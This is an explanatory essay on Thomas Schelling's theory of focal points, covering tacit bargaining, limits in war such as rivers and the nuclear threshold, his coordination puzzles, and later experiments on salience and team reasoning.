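# Focal Points in Schelling's Theory of Tacit Bargaining and Limited War

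## What is a focal point, and why would enemies need one?

A focal point is an outcome that people converge on without agreeing to it, because each expects the others to expect it. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd and both walk back to the main entrance have found one. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the idea in the late 1950s. He argued that governments at war can sometimes settle on limits to the fighting in much the same way, although they barely talk and have good reason to distrust each other.

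Schelling first published the core of the argument in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), an article he wrote while teaching at Yale. He made the article a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), as part of a wider theory of threats, promises and surprise attack, and applied the theory to the wars and crises of the day in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The game theorist Roger Myerson still ranked the focal-point effect among the most important ideas in social theory in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009).

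### Why a limited war needs some kind of agreement

In a limited war, at least one side chooses not to use all the means available to it or attack all the targets and territory it could. Schelling's main example was Korea. In extracts from *Arms and Influence* reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he noted that the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China and its enemies did not bomb the vital area around Pusan in the south. Within those limits, the armies fought as hard as they could.

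Such restraint makes sense because enemies who disagree about everything in dispute may still both prefer a smaller war to a larger one. Schelling argued that pure opposition between enemies is a special case that would arise in a war of extermination and hardly anywhere else. This was less obvious in 1960 than it seems now. Schelling later recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former minister in Britain's Labour government, who admitted that he had always thought of conflict and common interest as separate things, never as parts of one structure.

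Enemies who both want to limit a war still have to recognise the same limit, which is hard to arrange during the fighting. Communication between them is difficult, and each may fear that offering to negotiate will make it look eager to stop. One side may even prefer to leave the limits unsettled, because it benefits from the other's fear of an unlimited war.

In tacit bargaining, the parties settle a conflict of interest through actions and shared expectations, with little or no communication, whereas in explicit bargaining they can talk and make offers. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the example of two trucks full of dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. One driver has to back up, and they may decide which one without speaking. Enemies in a limited war bargain tacitly over the war's outcome and, at the same time, over the rules for fighting it.

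Those rules often consist of thresholds. A threshold is a recognised line whose crossing both sides treat as a change in the kind of war. Escalation is an increase in the scope or violence of a conflict, especially across a threshold. One passage that Isegoria reprints gives an example from the border between Israel and Syria. Syrian artillery had often harassed Israeli military outposts, and Israel had answered with ground fire. When the Syrian guns fired on civilians in late 1964, Israel sent aircraft against them. Schelling had heard that Israel chose aircraft partly as a matter of form, because Syria had departed from routine in a serious way and Israel would do the same. The routine had worked as a rule, and both sides could tell when someone broke it.

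### Games with more than one answer

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, makes the problem more precise. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each side, in which no side can gain by changing only its own choice. In a coordination game, each side does best by matching the other's choice, and several matches are possible, so there are several equilibria. Myerson illustrates this with a game between two players who can each be friendly or aggressive, and contrasts that game with the better-known prisoners' dilemma. The numbers are payoffs, meaning how much each player values the result, with player A's listed first.

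| Choices | Coordination game | Prisoners' dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both friendly | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| A friendly, B aggressive | 0, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A aggressive, B friendly | 4, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Both aggressive | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the coordination game, a player who expects friendliness should be friendly, for a payoff of 5 rather than 4, and a player who expects aggression should be aggressive, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are therefore both equilibria, although mutual aggression leaves both players worse off. Players can't work out from the payoffs which equilibrium to expect. Anything in their culture, history or surroundings that draws their attention to one of them can lead them to expect it, which gives them good reason to act on it.

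A focal point cannot help in the prisoners' dilemma, because there is only one equilibrium. Each player does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 2 against 0). This matters for war, because an army can often gain by breaking a limit while its enemy keeps to it. Restraint then depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose, as Myerson does, that the players go through the prisoners' dilemma first and the coordination game second, and that both plan to be friendly until someone is aggressive, and to be aggressive from then on. A player who cheats in the first round gains 2, by getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 3 in the second round, by getting 2 instead of 5, and so ends up worse off by 1.

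Schelling thought that nothing enforces wartime limits except the threat that the other side will retaliate or drop its own restraint. A focal point can therefore help enemies choose only among limits that each side would keep as long as the other did. It can't help if one side would gain from breaking the limit even after retaliation.

### The puzzles

Schelling tested whether people can coordinate without talking by giving a set of puzzles to people he knew or could reach, an "unscientific sample," as he called it. In the first group of puzzles, the players had identical interests because they won if their answers matched and got nothing otherwise.

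| Task | Favourite answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Choose a place to meet in New York City | Information booth, Grand Central Station | An absolute majority |
| Choose a time for that meeting | Noon | Virtually all |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name a sum of money, which each wins if all name it | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
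| Split $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Find a fellow parachutist on a shared map | The bridge | 7 of 8 |

Some of these rates are far better than chance. Two people drawn from Schelling's sample would match on heads or tails about three times in four, compared with half the time if they tossed coins. In the grid, about a third of all pairs would match on the upper left corner alone, compared with one in sixteen if they ticked squares at random. The money question produced less agreement, though all but three answers were powers of ten. The New York result is partly due to geography, since the respondents, as Schelling pointed out, lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and people from New Haven arrive in the city at Grand Central.

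To show how people can coordinate without communicating, Schelling gives the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store, with no plan for where to meet. She will go wherever she predicts he will go, so he can't simply ask where she would most like to go or predict her choice on its own. He has to ask what she would do if she were wondering what he would do if he were wondering about her, and so on without end. Each expectation depends on another, so extending the reasoning never produces an answer. The couple can solve the problem only if some place seems obvious to both of them, and each thinks it seems obvious to the other.

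An option is salient, or prominent, when it stands out from the alternatives for everyone concerned. Which option stands out depends on who is looking. Schelling remarked that people lost on a circular plain may naturally head for the centre, but that only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Precedent, symmetry, accidental features of a layout and what the players know about each other can all make an option salient. Schelling thought poets might be better than logicians at finding such options.

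A focal point needs to be unique as well as prominent. The lost-and-found counter is a good meeting place unless the store has several. Schelling tested this with different versions of the parachutists' map. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads. When it had many crossroads and one house, most went to the house. A house may catch the eye more than a crossroads does, but if there are three similar houses, two people who both decide on "a house" have only a one in three chance of meeting. Anyone who sees this has a reason to look for something that occurs only once. In one trial with a single house, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one and met nobody.

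### Two armies and a river

So far the players have wanted the same thing. Enemies in a war have conflicting interests, and Schelling moved towards that case by supposing that the parachutists dislike walking. Each would now prefer a meeting place close to where he landed. If they could talk, they would argue about it. Since they cannot, the bridge is the only place each can expect the other to choose. Whoever landed nearer to it does better, simply because of the layout of the map.

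The same thing happens with money. Two people, without talking, each write down a claim to a share of $100. They receive their claims if the total is no more than $100; otherwise they get nothing. Every division of the full amount is an equilibrium, because if one player claims $70, the other can do no better than $30. Yet 36 of 40 respondents claimed exactly $50. Fairness is one explanation, but Schelling doubted that it was the whole explanation. A companion puzzle supports him, because the obvious answer changed with the information respondents were given. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a joint tax of $25, again without talking. This was also a division of a fixed sum, but respondents knew the incomes, and most (five of the six with the higher income, seven of the ten with the lower) chose shares of $15 and $10, in proportion to income. When Schelling added family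 sizes and spending habits to the question, most chose an even split.

The puzzle closest to war puts the respondent in command of an army. Two forces stand at different points on a map with houses, roads, a pond and a river. Each commander wants as much of the area as he can get but also wants to avoid a battle. Without communicating, each must order his troops to occupy a line. If the two lines overlap, the armies fight and both lose. If the lines leave a large gap, the empty ground makes a clash inevitable. Each side keeps what it holds in peace only if the lines coincide or very nearly do.

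The two could meet on countless lines, yet 14 of 22 commanders on one side and 14 of 23 on the other drew their line exactly along the river. If one commander from each side is picked at random, the chance that both stop at the river is 14/22 times 14/23, or about 39%. Among the 56 possible pairs of commanders who avoided the river, only one matched, a rate of under 2%. One of these figures must be wrong, since 14 of 23 leaves nine commanders off the river on the second side, while 56 pairs (eight times seven) implies seven. If the second side had 21 commanders, the chance of meeting at the river rises to 42%, which hardly changes the comparison.

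The same figures show why a commander would stop at the river even if he disliked the division. Against the 22 opponents on the first side, stopping there gave him a 64% chance of avoiding a battle. No more than one of them had drawn any other line, so the best alternative offered less than 5%. He would order his troops elsewhere only if he valued the extra land very highly or minded a battle very little. In principle, a road might have served as well as the river, but the map had only one river and several roads, with nothing to indicate which road to use.

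These data are thin. No puzzle with a full count had more than about 45 respondents, and the parachutists' map had eight. Schelling also drew the map himself, with a single conspicuous river. The experiment shows that people can find that river, but not that real terrain or a real war will contain anything as clear. Other researchers have since run controlled experiments on the same question. Schelling claimed little for his own puzzles. He thought the limits observed in Korea and the absence of gas from the battlefields of the Second World War were more persuasive evidence that a war could stay limited. He used the puzzles to suggest where enemies might look for terms, and concluded from them that the terms would have to differ from the alternatives in kind and not merely in degree.

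## Why did Schelling think limits must differ in kind and not in degree?

By the late 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and some strategists argued that these were just another kind of artillery. Schelling answered them in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. He accepted that the physical differences had become small but denied that this settled the matter. He pointed out that land a hundred miles north of the Soviet border with Iran is much like land a hundred miles south of it, yet an army that crossed the border would change the war. He thought enemies could rarely settle on the same stopping place when the options differed only in degree.

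### Why a smooth scale offers nowhere to stop

Two enemies might both prefer any of many limits to no limit at all. Each then has to guess which limit the other will choose, like the couple in the department store.

Each side struggles to guess which limit the other will observe when the possible limits lie along a smooth scale, such as the number of nuclear weapons used. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reprints, Schelling asks why, if ten are acceptable, eleven, twenty or a hundred are not, and how close to a village a bomb may fall if troops in the field are the only permitted target. Any reason for stopping at ten is almost as good a reason for stopping at nine or eleven, so a commander who has settled on ten has no grounds for thinking that his enemy has chosen the same number.

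Expectations can therefore converge only where something marks a break in the scale, such as zero, a coastline, the nationality of the troops, or the difference between fighting on the ground and in the air. The United States gave the French equipment but no soldiers for their war in Indochina. Schelling thought it could have added air support and still made clear that it would limit its involvement to the air. A limit on the number of ground troops would have been harder to convey, because the first few thousand soldiers look much the same whether or not more will follow. He recognized that an economist might object that the distinction between men and equipment makes little military sense, since each can replace the other in a campaign. He answered that limits in war rest on tradition and precedent, and that a distinction both sides are used to can work even if it has no other justification.

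An option has distinctness when it differs in kind from the alternatives, whether or not it is famous or prominent. The contrast between kind and degree is not strict, since Schelling counted two quantities, a half share and a latitude of 38 degrees, as focal points. A point on a scale can serve as a limit if something besides the scale singles it out, as equality does for a half share and the habit of printing lines of latitude on maps does for the parallel. His argument rules out only points that nothing distinguishes except their distance from other points.

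It also helps if the limit exists before anyone needs it. Schelling observed that a line a little north or south of the Yalu River would have had to be "proposed," while the river itself had only to be "accepted." Enemies at war may have no way to make proposals. He explained the Geneva conventions in the same way. In the Second World War, governments with few scruples kept many of the rules on prisoners and hospitals, although nobody could force them to. He thought they did it for the sake of reciprocity, and that it helped to have only one document to accept. If there had been several rival conventions with different details, the enemies might have found it harder to settle on one. The conventions were full of fine print, and few of their provisions differed in kind from the alternatives, but the text as a whole stood out because the only other choice was to have no rules.

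### Where a retreat can stop

The same reasoning applies to concessions. A bargainer who has been demanding 60 per cent can drop to 50 and hold there, because equal shares are an obvious place to stop. If he drops to 49, Schelling argued, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. He has given up only one more point, but he has lost his reason for standing firm, and whatever persuaded him to accept less than an equal share could persuade him to accept even less.

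An army that falls back to a river is like the bargainer at 50 per cent. Both sides can expect it to make a stand there. If it yields the river too, the enemy has no reason to expect a determined stand at any particular place behind the river. The river also helps the advancing side, which can push its opponent back that far without seeming to demand an unlimited retreat, so the defenders can give up some ground without concluding that the enemy wants all of it.

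Real rivers complicate this because they are also hard to cross under fire, so an army may stop at one for purely military reasons. Schelling acknowledged the difficulty when he discussed the strait between the Chinese mainland and Formosa (now Taiwan), where the Nationalist and Communist governments had faced each other since 1949. He agreed that water favours the defender, but he thought it also mattered that an island is a single unit. If the Nationalists had given up part of the island, or the Communists had left them part of the mainland, the resulting line would have been unstable. We can't tell from this case which reason mattered more, since either would lead us to expect a line at the water's edge.

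The retreat argument also explains why a government might risk a great deal over a small intrusion. If Western troops crossed ten miles into the Soviet Union during a war in a neighbouring country and Moscow tolerated it, nobody would have a reason to think it would fight at the eleventh mile. Schelling concluded that the Soviet government would have to respond dramatically to even a modest crossing, or in effect admit that its territory was open to a gradually expanding war. The border would matter because there was no other obvious line behind it, not because any law obliged Moscow to respond.

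### What keeps a tacit rule in force

Schelling thought enemies might hesitate to break a tacit rule for reasons besides fear of retaliation. They may not find a replacement in time to stop the war from growing, and the replacement might be worse for both of them. A breach also weakens the remaining rules by showing that neither side can take any rule for granted. For these reasons, he thought, a government might accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break the rules.

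On this view, a limit is stronger when it has no good substitutes. If a second, equally obvious line lay just beyond the first, a government could cross the first and hope to stop at the second. The fear of having no other limit protects the existing one, but it also makes a breach more dangerous, because people who believe that restraint ends at that line will expect the worst once someone crosses it. In a passage that Isegoria reprints, Schelling warned that such expectations could make rapid escalation more likely after the first use of a nuclear weapon.

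The need for a recognisable limit also affects how a government should retaliate. A local attack suggests a limit, the place where it happened. Both sides can still see that limit if the victim replies in the same place, but if the victim replies somewhere else and by other means, the attacker has to work out the new limits before deciding how to respond. Schelling thought that leaving the area of the original attack made it harder to find any limit at all. He did not conclude that governments should always reply locally, since the victim might be unable to accept the limit implied by the attack.

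Governments often choose responses closely related to the offence, even when they could explain a different choice in words. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1960 about American U-2 spy flights, he hinted that rockets might hit the foreign bases the planes flew from. Schelling noted that Khrushchev could as easily have threatened a Pakistani ship or railway. Schelling thought the pattern was real, but he was unsure whether there were good reasons for it or it came from a lack of imagination.

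### Detecting a breach and expecting a limit

Schelling accepted the more familiar argument that sharp limits are better because people can tell when someone breaks them. In *Arms and Influence* he noted that a pilot can recognise a river more easily than a line on his chart, and that commanders can enforce a ban on a weapon more easily than a list of forbidden targets. He also thought a limit was more likely to last if everyone would notice a crossing.

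In the appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that the need for limits that differ in kind is "not just a matter of making violations easy to recognize." Being able to detect violations matters once both sides know what the limit is, but it doesn't help them arrive at the same limit in the first place.

Two invented cases show the difference between a limit that is easy to check and one that is easy to guess. Suppose radar operators can count every aircraft that crosses a front, so a ceiling of 37 flights a day would be easy to check. Without talks, no government would guess that its enemy had chosen 37. Both sides could easily think of a rule against sending any secret agents across a border, but they would have great trouble checking it. Better surveillance would make the rule about agents more workable, but it would not make 37 the obvious number of flights.

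People tend to treat the two reasons as one because many good limits satisfy both. A river is easy to think of, and an army can hardly cross one by accident. The difference matters most when the parties can negotiate. According to a passage on Isegoria, negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Once a treaty has fixed a number, each side knows it and has only to check that the other complies. Schelling's conclusion therefore applies to limits that enemies reach tacitly or through partial and haphazard negotiation, and doesn't imply that a detailed treaty must fail.

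### The prize test

Schelling proposed a test to separate what people can expect from what they can verify. Several people, working separately and without any prior arrangement, each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may go into as much detail as they like about the size of the weapons, who may use them, how often, against which targets, and with or without warning. They may also choose no limits at all, or no nuclear weapons at all. They win a prize only if everyone writes the same thing, no matter how humane or militarily sensible their individual answers are.

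Schelling predicted that people who wrote down simple, all-or-nothing limits would often match, while those who chose other kinds would match few others or none. The arithmetic below, in which all the figures are invented, illustrates why.

If two sides each pick at random from ten equally plausible ceilings on the number of weapons, they have a 10% chance of matching. Suppose they can also choose "none at all," and that each side has a 60% chance of choosing it and a 4% chance of choosing each ceiling. The chance that both choose "none at all" is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the chance that they match on a ceiling is 10 × 0.04², or 1.6%. Their overall chance of matching is therefore about 38%.

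| How each side chooses | Chance that the two match |
|---|---|
| At random among 10 ceilings | 10% |
| 60% "none at all," the rest spread over 10 ceilings | About 38% |
| At random among 100 ceilings | 1% |
| 60% "none at all," the rest spread over 100 ceilings | About 36% |

Dividing the scale more finely sharply reduces the chance of matching on a ceiling but barely affects the chance of matching on "none at all." Even a player who prefers a ceiling might therefore give it up. With ten ceilings, a player who writes "none at all" has a 60% chance of matching a randomly chosen opponent, while one who writes a particular ceiling has a 4% chance. If failing to match is worth nothing, the ceiling would have to be worth more than 15 times as much as a complete ban to be the better choice.

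It is less clear how well people perform in the exercise. Schelling returned to it in a footnote to *Arms and Influence*, but he gave no figures there and said only that the results are "usually suggestive." He thought the exercise gave words such as "simple" and "unique" an objective meaning, because one can count how many people give the same answer, but he did not claim that it proves which limits would hold in a war.

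The players in the test also want only to match, so unlike governments, they have no reason to prefer restraint. "No limits at all" is as simple as "no nuclear weapons at all." If half the players wrote one and half the other, half of all pairs would match, but half of those matches would be on unrestricted nuclear war. Simplicity alone doesn't rule out that outcome, so the argument also depends on its first assumption, that both enemies would prefer some limit to none.

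### When the parties can talk

Schelling thought that focal points still mattered in explicit bargaining, even though people who can make offers don't have to guess each other's choices and so might be expected to agree on 37 as easily as on zero. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a reader's summary of the book, describes this as one of the book's less familiar ideas and uses the now common name "Schelling points."

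Suppose a seller would take as little as $2,000 for a car, and the buyer would pay as much as $3,000. At any price in between, at least one of them would give up a little more rather than lose the deal, and the other probably suspects it. Each can call an offer final, but the other has little reason to believe it. The bargaining can end only at a price from which neither expects the other to retreat. Something other than talk has to make one price seem a natural place to stop, even if the only argument for it is that nobody can suggest a better one.

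Schelling relied mostly on examples he had noticed. A salesman who calculates a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to take off the $7.63. Negotiators often close a gap by splitting the difference. After looking at many formulas for contributions to UNRRA, the Allies' relief agency in the Second World War, governments settled on 1 per cent of gross national product. Several Middle Eastern oil agreements converged on equal shares within a few years of the war. Such examples are easy to collect, but they don't show how often bargainers end up at an awkward number. Schelling also admitted that the UNRRA formula was the one the United States wanted.

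One of his puzzles comes closer to a test. A man loses $16 and another finds it. The owner offers a reward of $2, and the finder demands half. Each must then write down a claim without further discussion, and they lose all the money if the claims add up to more than $16. Before they write, a respected mediator suggests to each that the owner take $11 and the finder $5. All eight owners and all seven finders in Schelling's sample followed the suggestion, although the mediator had no power over them and gave only a rough reason for his figures; his proposal was simply the one that both had heard.

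The players in the puzzle can never talk to each other, so Schelling extended its result to ordinary negotiation by analogy. He argued that people who can't communicate can find an obvious outcome, and that the same outcome remains obvious when they can talk. He expected it to have less influence then, and allowed that talking might produce a different focal point. But he also thought talking could make agreement harder, because negotiators have more possible compromises to consider and more wording to dispute. In *Arms and Influence*, he compared tacit bargaining to a standard-form contract, which saves people from arguing over every clause.

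### Framing the dispute

If the obvious outcome often wins, much of a bargainer's skill lies in deciding what will look obvious. Schelling gave the example of a committee dividing costs. Its answer may depend on whether its instructions call the payments "dues" or "taxes," and whether the staff provide figures for national income or the balance of payments. Members who took part in an earlier negotiation will remind the others of its settlement. These choices may decide much of the outcome before formal bargaining starts.

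Someone who dislikes the obvious answer can try to hide it by raising rival definitions and bringing in more data until nothing stands out, much as Schelling did when he added household details to the tax puzzle.

A proposal can shape the outcome even if nobody agrees to it. Schelling imagined two people in a plane, one of whom remarks idly that if he ever had to meet someone down there, he would head for the highest hill. The other hates climbing and is about to say so when the engine fails and they have to jump. Both will probably go to the hill, because it is the only place either has mentioned and each knows the other remembers it.

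In a related puzzle, two players had to choose the same letter out of five to win any money, and one player managed to propose R before the organiser stopped them from talking. For the player who received the proposal, R was worth $2 and another letter was worth $5. Eight of the nine people in this position still chose R. They had no way to suggest the better letter, so choosing it would probably have won them nothing.

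A focal limit can therefore be unfair. Schelling argued that the only limit two enemies can find may even be one that needlessly inconveniences both. An equal split can be unfair too. Splitting the difference with a kidnapper over the ransom has the same arithmetical appeal as splitting $100 between friends. Nine people playing for a few dollars show that someone can recognise an outcome as unfavourable and choose it anyway, but not that a government would accept a bad border for the same reason.

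### Many equilibria

Myerson puts the argument in terms of games with several equilibria. In one of his examples, two players each decide whether to claim a prize worth 99. If only one claims it, that player gets it. If both do, they fight and each loses 1. The payoffs are as follows, with A's listed first.

| Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both claim | −1, −1 |
| A claims, B defers | 99, 0 |
| A defers, B claims | 0, 99 |
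| Both defer | 0, 0 |

If both players expect A to claim, B does better to defer, getting 0 rather than −1. Likewise, A does better to defer if both expect B to claim. In another equilibrium, neither player knows whose claim will prevail, and each claims with 99% probability. Both then gain nothing on average, because the costs of fighting cancel out their winnings. A shared belief about who owns the prize avoids this waste, whoever the owner is. Even a coin flip could decide ownership, if both players accepted the result as final. The loser would respect it to avoid a fight, even without any sense of fairness.

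The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten spent years looking for a rule that would pick out one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. As Myerson recounts it, Schelling objected that any theorist's rule would be self-enforcing once everyone accepted it. A rule based on payoffs would then work for the same reason as any other convention. The value of a limit to each side may change smoothly, by degree, while the difference in kind that lets them coordinate comes from a map, a tradition or a habit of counting.

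Myerson applies the idea to borders and deterrence. A government may react strongly to a tiny violation of its border because a weak response could lead other countries to expect it to give up much more. For the threat to work, the government's enemies must know where the border is and what will happen if they cross it. Deterrence therefore requires coordination with the people it is meant to deter. If two neighbours place the border differently, each may see its own response as defence and the other's as aggression, so even a small disagreement can be damaging.

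His example is the Athenian attack on Melos in the Peloponnesian War. Athens could have been known for ruling every island in the Aegean, or only those that Ionian Greeks had settled. The Melians, who were Dorians, argued for the narrower rule. The Athenians feared that other islands would assume the broader one and revolt if Athens spared Melos, so they destroyed it. Both rules were simple and neither was a matter of degree, but the sides disagreed about which one the other islands would recognise.

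### What the argument leaves open

Schelling did not claim that enemies would find a limit or keep to one they had found. He wrote that his analysis gave "no new strong sense of probability" and no assurance that the next war would produce limits in time. He therefore recommended preparing before a war began. Governments could decide who would send and receive messages, and who would replace them if they were killed. They could also get used to working with mediators. He thought that in a nuclear war, twelve hours of confusion about how to make contact might ruin the chance of keeping the war limited.

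If enemies who never talked kept to an arbitrary number of flights a day for months, that would count against Schelling's theory. A war in which the armies crossed every obvious line would not count against it, because Schelling never said that such lines would hold.

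## How do people recognise a focal point, and can an observer predict it?

Schelling knew that 36 of the 42 people he asked had named heads, but not why. They might have liked heads, expected other people to say it without thinking, or looked for the answer that would best help two people match. These ways of choosing sometimes lead to different answers, so anyone trying to predict where enemies will converge needs to know which one people used. Economists have tried to distinguish them in pure coordination games, where the players' interests coincide and no player prefers one match to another.

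### Picking, guessing and matching

The experiments build on *The Nature of Salience* by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994). They called whatever attracts a person who has no reason to think about anyone else primary salience, and whatever attracts a person who is thinking about what will attract others secondary salience. Players in their games matched far more often than they would have by chance, which confirmed Schelling's informal results.

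Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, gave lists of options to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham and compared three tasks. Some people picked any option they liked, others guessed what a partner had picked, and others worked in pairs and earned a reward only if both chose the same option.

The researchers compared the tasks using an index, which is the chance that two people drawn at random had given the same answer, divided by the chance of a match if people answered at random. An index of 1 means no agreement beyond luck. With five options, complete agreement gives an index of 5. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, report the averages over 14 lists in each city, with around 50 participants.

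| Task | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Pick freely | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Guess a partner's pick | 1.27 | 1.98 |
| Try to match | 1.85 | 2.18 |

Shared taste explains very little of people's success at matching, since free picks were nearly as scattered as random ones in both cities. In Nottingham, most of the improvement came as soon as people thought about what others would pick. In Amsterdam, guessing others' picks hardly helped, and people converged only when they were trying to match. The Amsterdam participants must have been using something besides their predictions of each other's tastes.

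### Two explanations

One explanation is level-k reasoning, which belongs to a family known as cognitive hierarchy theories. It starts from a level-0 player, who doesn't think strategically and picks whatever appeals to her. A level-1 player assumes that his partner is at level 0 and chooses the option she is most likely to pick. A level-2 player assumes that his partner is at level 1, and so on. When every match pays the same, the best reply to any option is to choose it too, so players at higher levels choose the same option as the level-1 player. If people reason this way, their choices when trying to match a partner should be much like their guesses about what a partner would pick without trying to match.

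The other explanation is team reasoning, in which each player looks for a rule that would serve everyone if everyone followed it. One of the Amsterdam lists contained Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Two players who follow the rule "choose a capital" and pick among the four at random match a quarter of the time. If they both follow the rule "choose the town that isn't a capital," they always match. Neither has to like Mannheim or think that anyone would pick it spontaneously. When players try to match, team reasoning should therefore lead them away from what they guess others would pick spontaneously and towards any option that a simple rule singles out.

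The Dutch players behaved like team reasoners. Only 17% guessed that a partner had picked Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they were trying to match. The English players had a similar list of Berlin, Calais, Paris, Prague and Rome, but they ignored Calais, the odd one out. They chose Paris in 51% of their guesses and 61% of their attempts to match. From another list, of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, they chose Florida by a large margin, although Ontario is the only one in Canada.

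Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people can judge which kind of reasoning a situation calls for, an ability "at a conceptual level above" either theory. They did not attribute the difference to national character. The lists may account for some of it. The English list included a plausible favourite, Paris, while none of the four capitals on the Dutch list stands out so clearly, which made the popular choice much easier to guess in Nottingham than in Amsterdam.

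A preference for the odd one out is also weaker evidence of team reasoning than it looks. Bardsley and Ule, in *Focal Points Revisited* (2017), point out that much of the data might have a simpler explanation, that each player makes the best reply to a partner she expects to choose at random. Suppose a Dutch player divides the list into "a capital" and "the other one," and thinks her partner is equally likely to go for either kind. She then gives her partner a 50% chance of picking Mannheim and a 12.5% chance of picking each capital, so Mannheim is her best choice even if she never thinks of them as a team. Bardsley and Ule regarded it as well established that people coordinate on focal points, but not how they do it.

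### Tianjin beside Lincoln and Washington

Neither explanation predicts what people will choose when one option is famous and another is different from the rest. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) tested this case in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. Their players, business students at the University of California, San Diego, each chose one of three names and earned $5 if a partner chose the same one. Each player first shuffled the cards showing the names, so partners could not coordinate by choosing the top card.

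Each set of cards had two American presidents and one Chinese city. The presidents were either famous (Abraham Lincoln and George Washington) or obscure (James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce), and the city was either Shanghai or the less famous Tianjin. Separate groups either guessed which option a partner had freely picked or looked for the one that differed from the others. The first three columns of figures give the share of players who chose the city in each task. The last column, calculated from the published index, gives the chance that two players trying to match would succeed. Random choice would give 33%.

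| Options | Guessed the city | Tried to match on it | Named it as different | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin, two obscure presidents | 46% | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| Shanghai, two famous presidents | 51% | 38% | 92% | 33% |
| Shanghai, two obscure presidents | 76% | 74% | 94% | 58% |
| Tianjin, two famous presidents | 16% | 22% | 80% | 34% |

Tianjin appears in two sets and is the only city in each. In the set with two presidents whom few people think about, nearly two-thirds of players chose it. In the set with Lincoln and Washington, 22% chose it and the rest split almost evenly between the presidents, so players matched no more often than if they had chosen at random. Players could see that Tianjin was different, since 80% chose it when the task was to find the different option. At that rate, two players would match about 65% of the time.

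Choosing Washington made sense for each player individually. Given what everyone else did, a player who chose Washington had about a 40% chance of matching, while one who switched to Tianjin had 22%. Players would have gained from Tianjin only if many of them had switched together. Team reasoning is supposed to solve this kind of problem, but in this case it mostly didn't.

The same thing happened with photographs of three women and one man. When all four were strangers, 57% of players tried to match on the man, compared with 35% when all four were celebrities. The man attracted 90% of players when he was the only celebrity, but only 25% when he was the only stranger. Some players still looked for a difference when all four were famous, since only 6% had guessed that a partner would pick the man from that set, far fewer than the 35% who tried to match on him.

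A pilot study with airlines makes it less likely that people chose Lincoln because they liked him rather than because he was famous. Students on the whole neither liked nor disliked American, United and jetBlue, and most considered American or United the most prominent. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked which airline was different from the other two, 82% named jetBlue, but only 20% chose it when trying to match. The rest split equally between American and United.

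These are small games played for small sums at one university, and the players had no time to discuss or investigate anything, whereas governments think for longer. But the results show a gap in Schelling's account. He wanted a focal point to be both prominent and unique, and when his parachutists had to choose between many crossroads and a single house, most chose the house. Neither the house nor the crossroads was famous. Suppose two armies could stop at any of three famous rivers or at the only railway line in the region. The railway is unique, but if commanders behaved like the students in San Diego, most would choose among the rivers and often end up at different ones.

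Prominence and distinctness therefore need separate treatment. An option with both is the safest choice, as Shanghai was when listed with obscure presidents. Distinctness can be enough when nothing else attracts attention, but it is a poor guide when several alternatives are famous. A theory that calls an option "salient" in either case will predict that people converge on Tianjin whatever the alternatives are. An observer trying to predict a limit in war has to consider all the alternatives, not only whether a proposed limit differs in kind.

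### Learning from earlier rounds

Enemies may face the same choice repeatedly, and practice might teach them to use a difference they overlooked at first. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rottenstreich had students play seven rounds, each with a new anonymous partner, and showed them after every round how the whole group had chosen.

Some groups saw the same names in every round: the actresses Jennifer Lawrence and Scarlett Johansson and the actor Adam Driver. The median matching rate for these groups rose from 37% in the first round to 85% in the last, because they followed whichever name had taken an early lead. Driver, the odd one out, fell from 22% of choices to 13%. Other groups saw new names in every round, one of which always differed from the rest, as in Honda, Toyota and the Pacific Ocean. Their matching rate began at 42% and ended at 34%. The share choosing the odd one out reached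 52% in the sixth round but fell back to 30% in the seventh.

The players, then, mostly learned to follow precedent. This fits Schelling's view that a limit can rest on habit alone, but it also means the limit may depend on what the players happened to choose at the start. An observer could not have predicted which name a given group would settle on from the list of options alone, but would have had a much better chance after seeing the first round.

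Unlike these players, two enemies at war keep meeting each other. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe an experiment by Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui (2012) in which partners stayed together over many rounds of choosing among pictures. At first people chose pictures they liked. Later, many pairs developed their own conventions and matched more often than chance, although different pairs matched on very different pictures. In this design players did learn something they could apply to new choices. Seeing what one particular partner had done may have helped, but nobody has yet isolated the reason.

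### Naming the focal point in advance

Critics can object that focal points are identified only afterwards. If an army stops at a river, an observer can call the river the focal point, but the observer could have said the same of a road if the army had stopped there. With enough ingenuity, one can find something special about almost any stopping place. If the theory fits wherever the army stops, it doesn't explain why the army stopped where it did.

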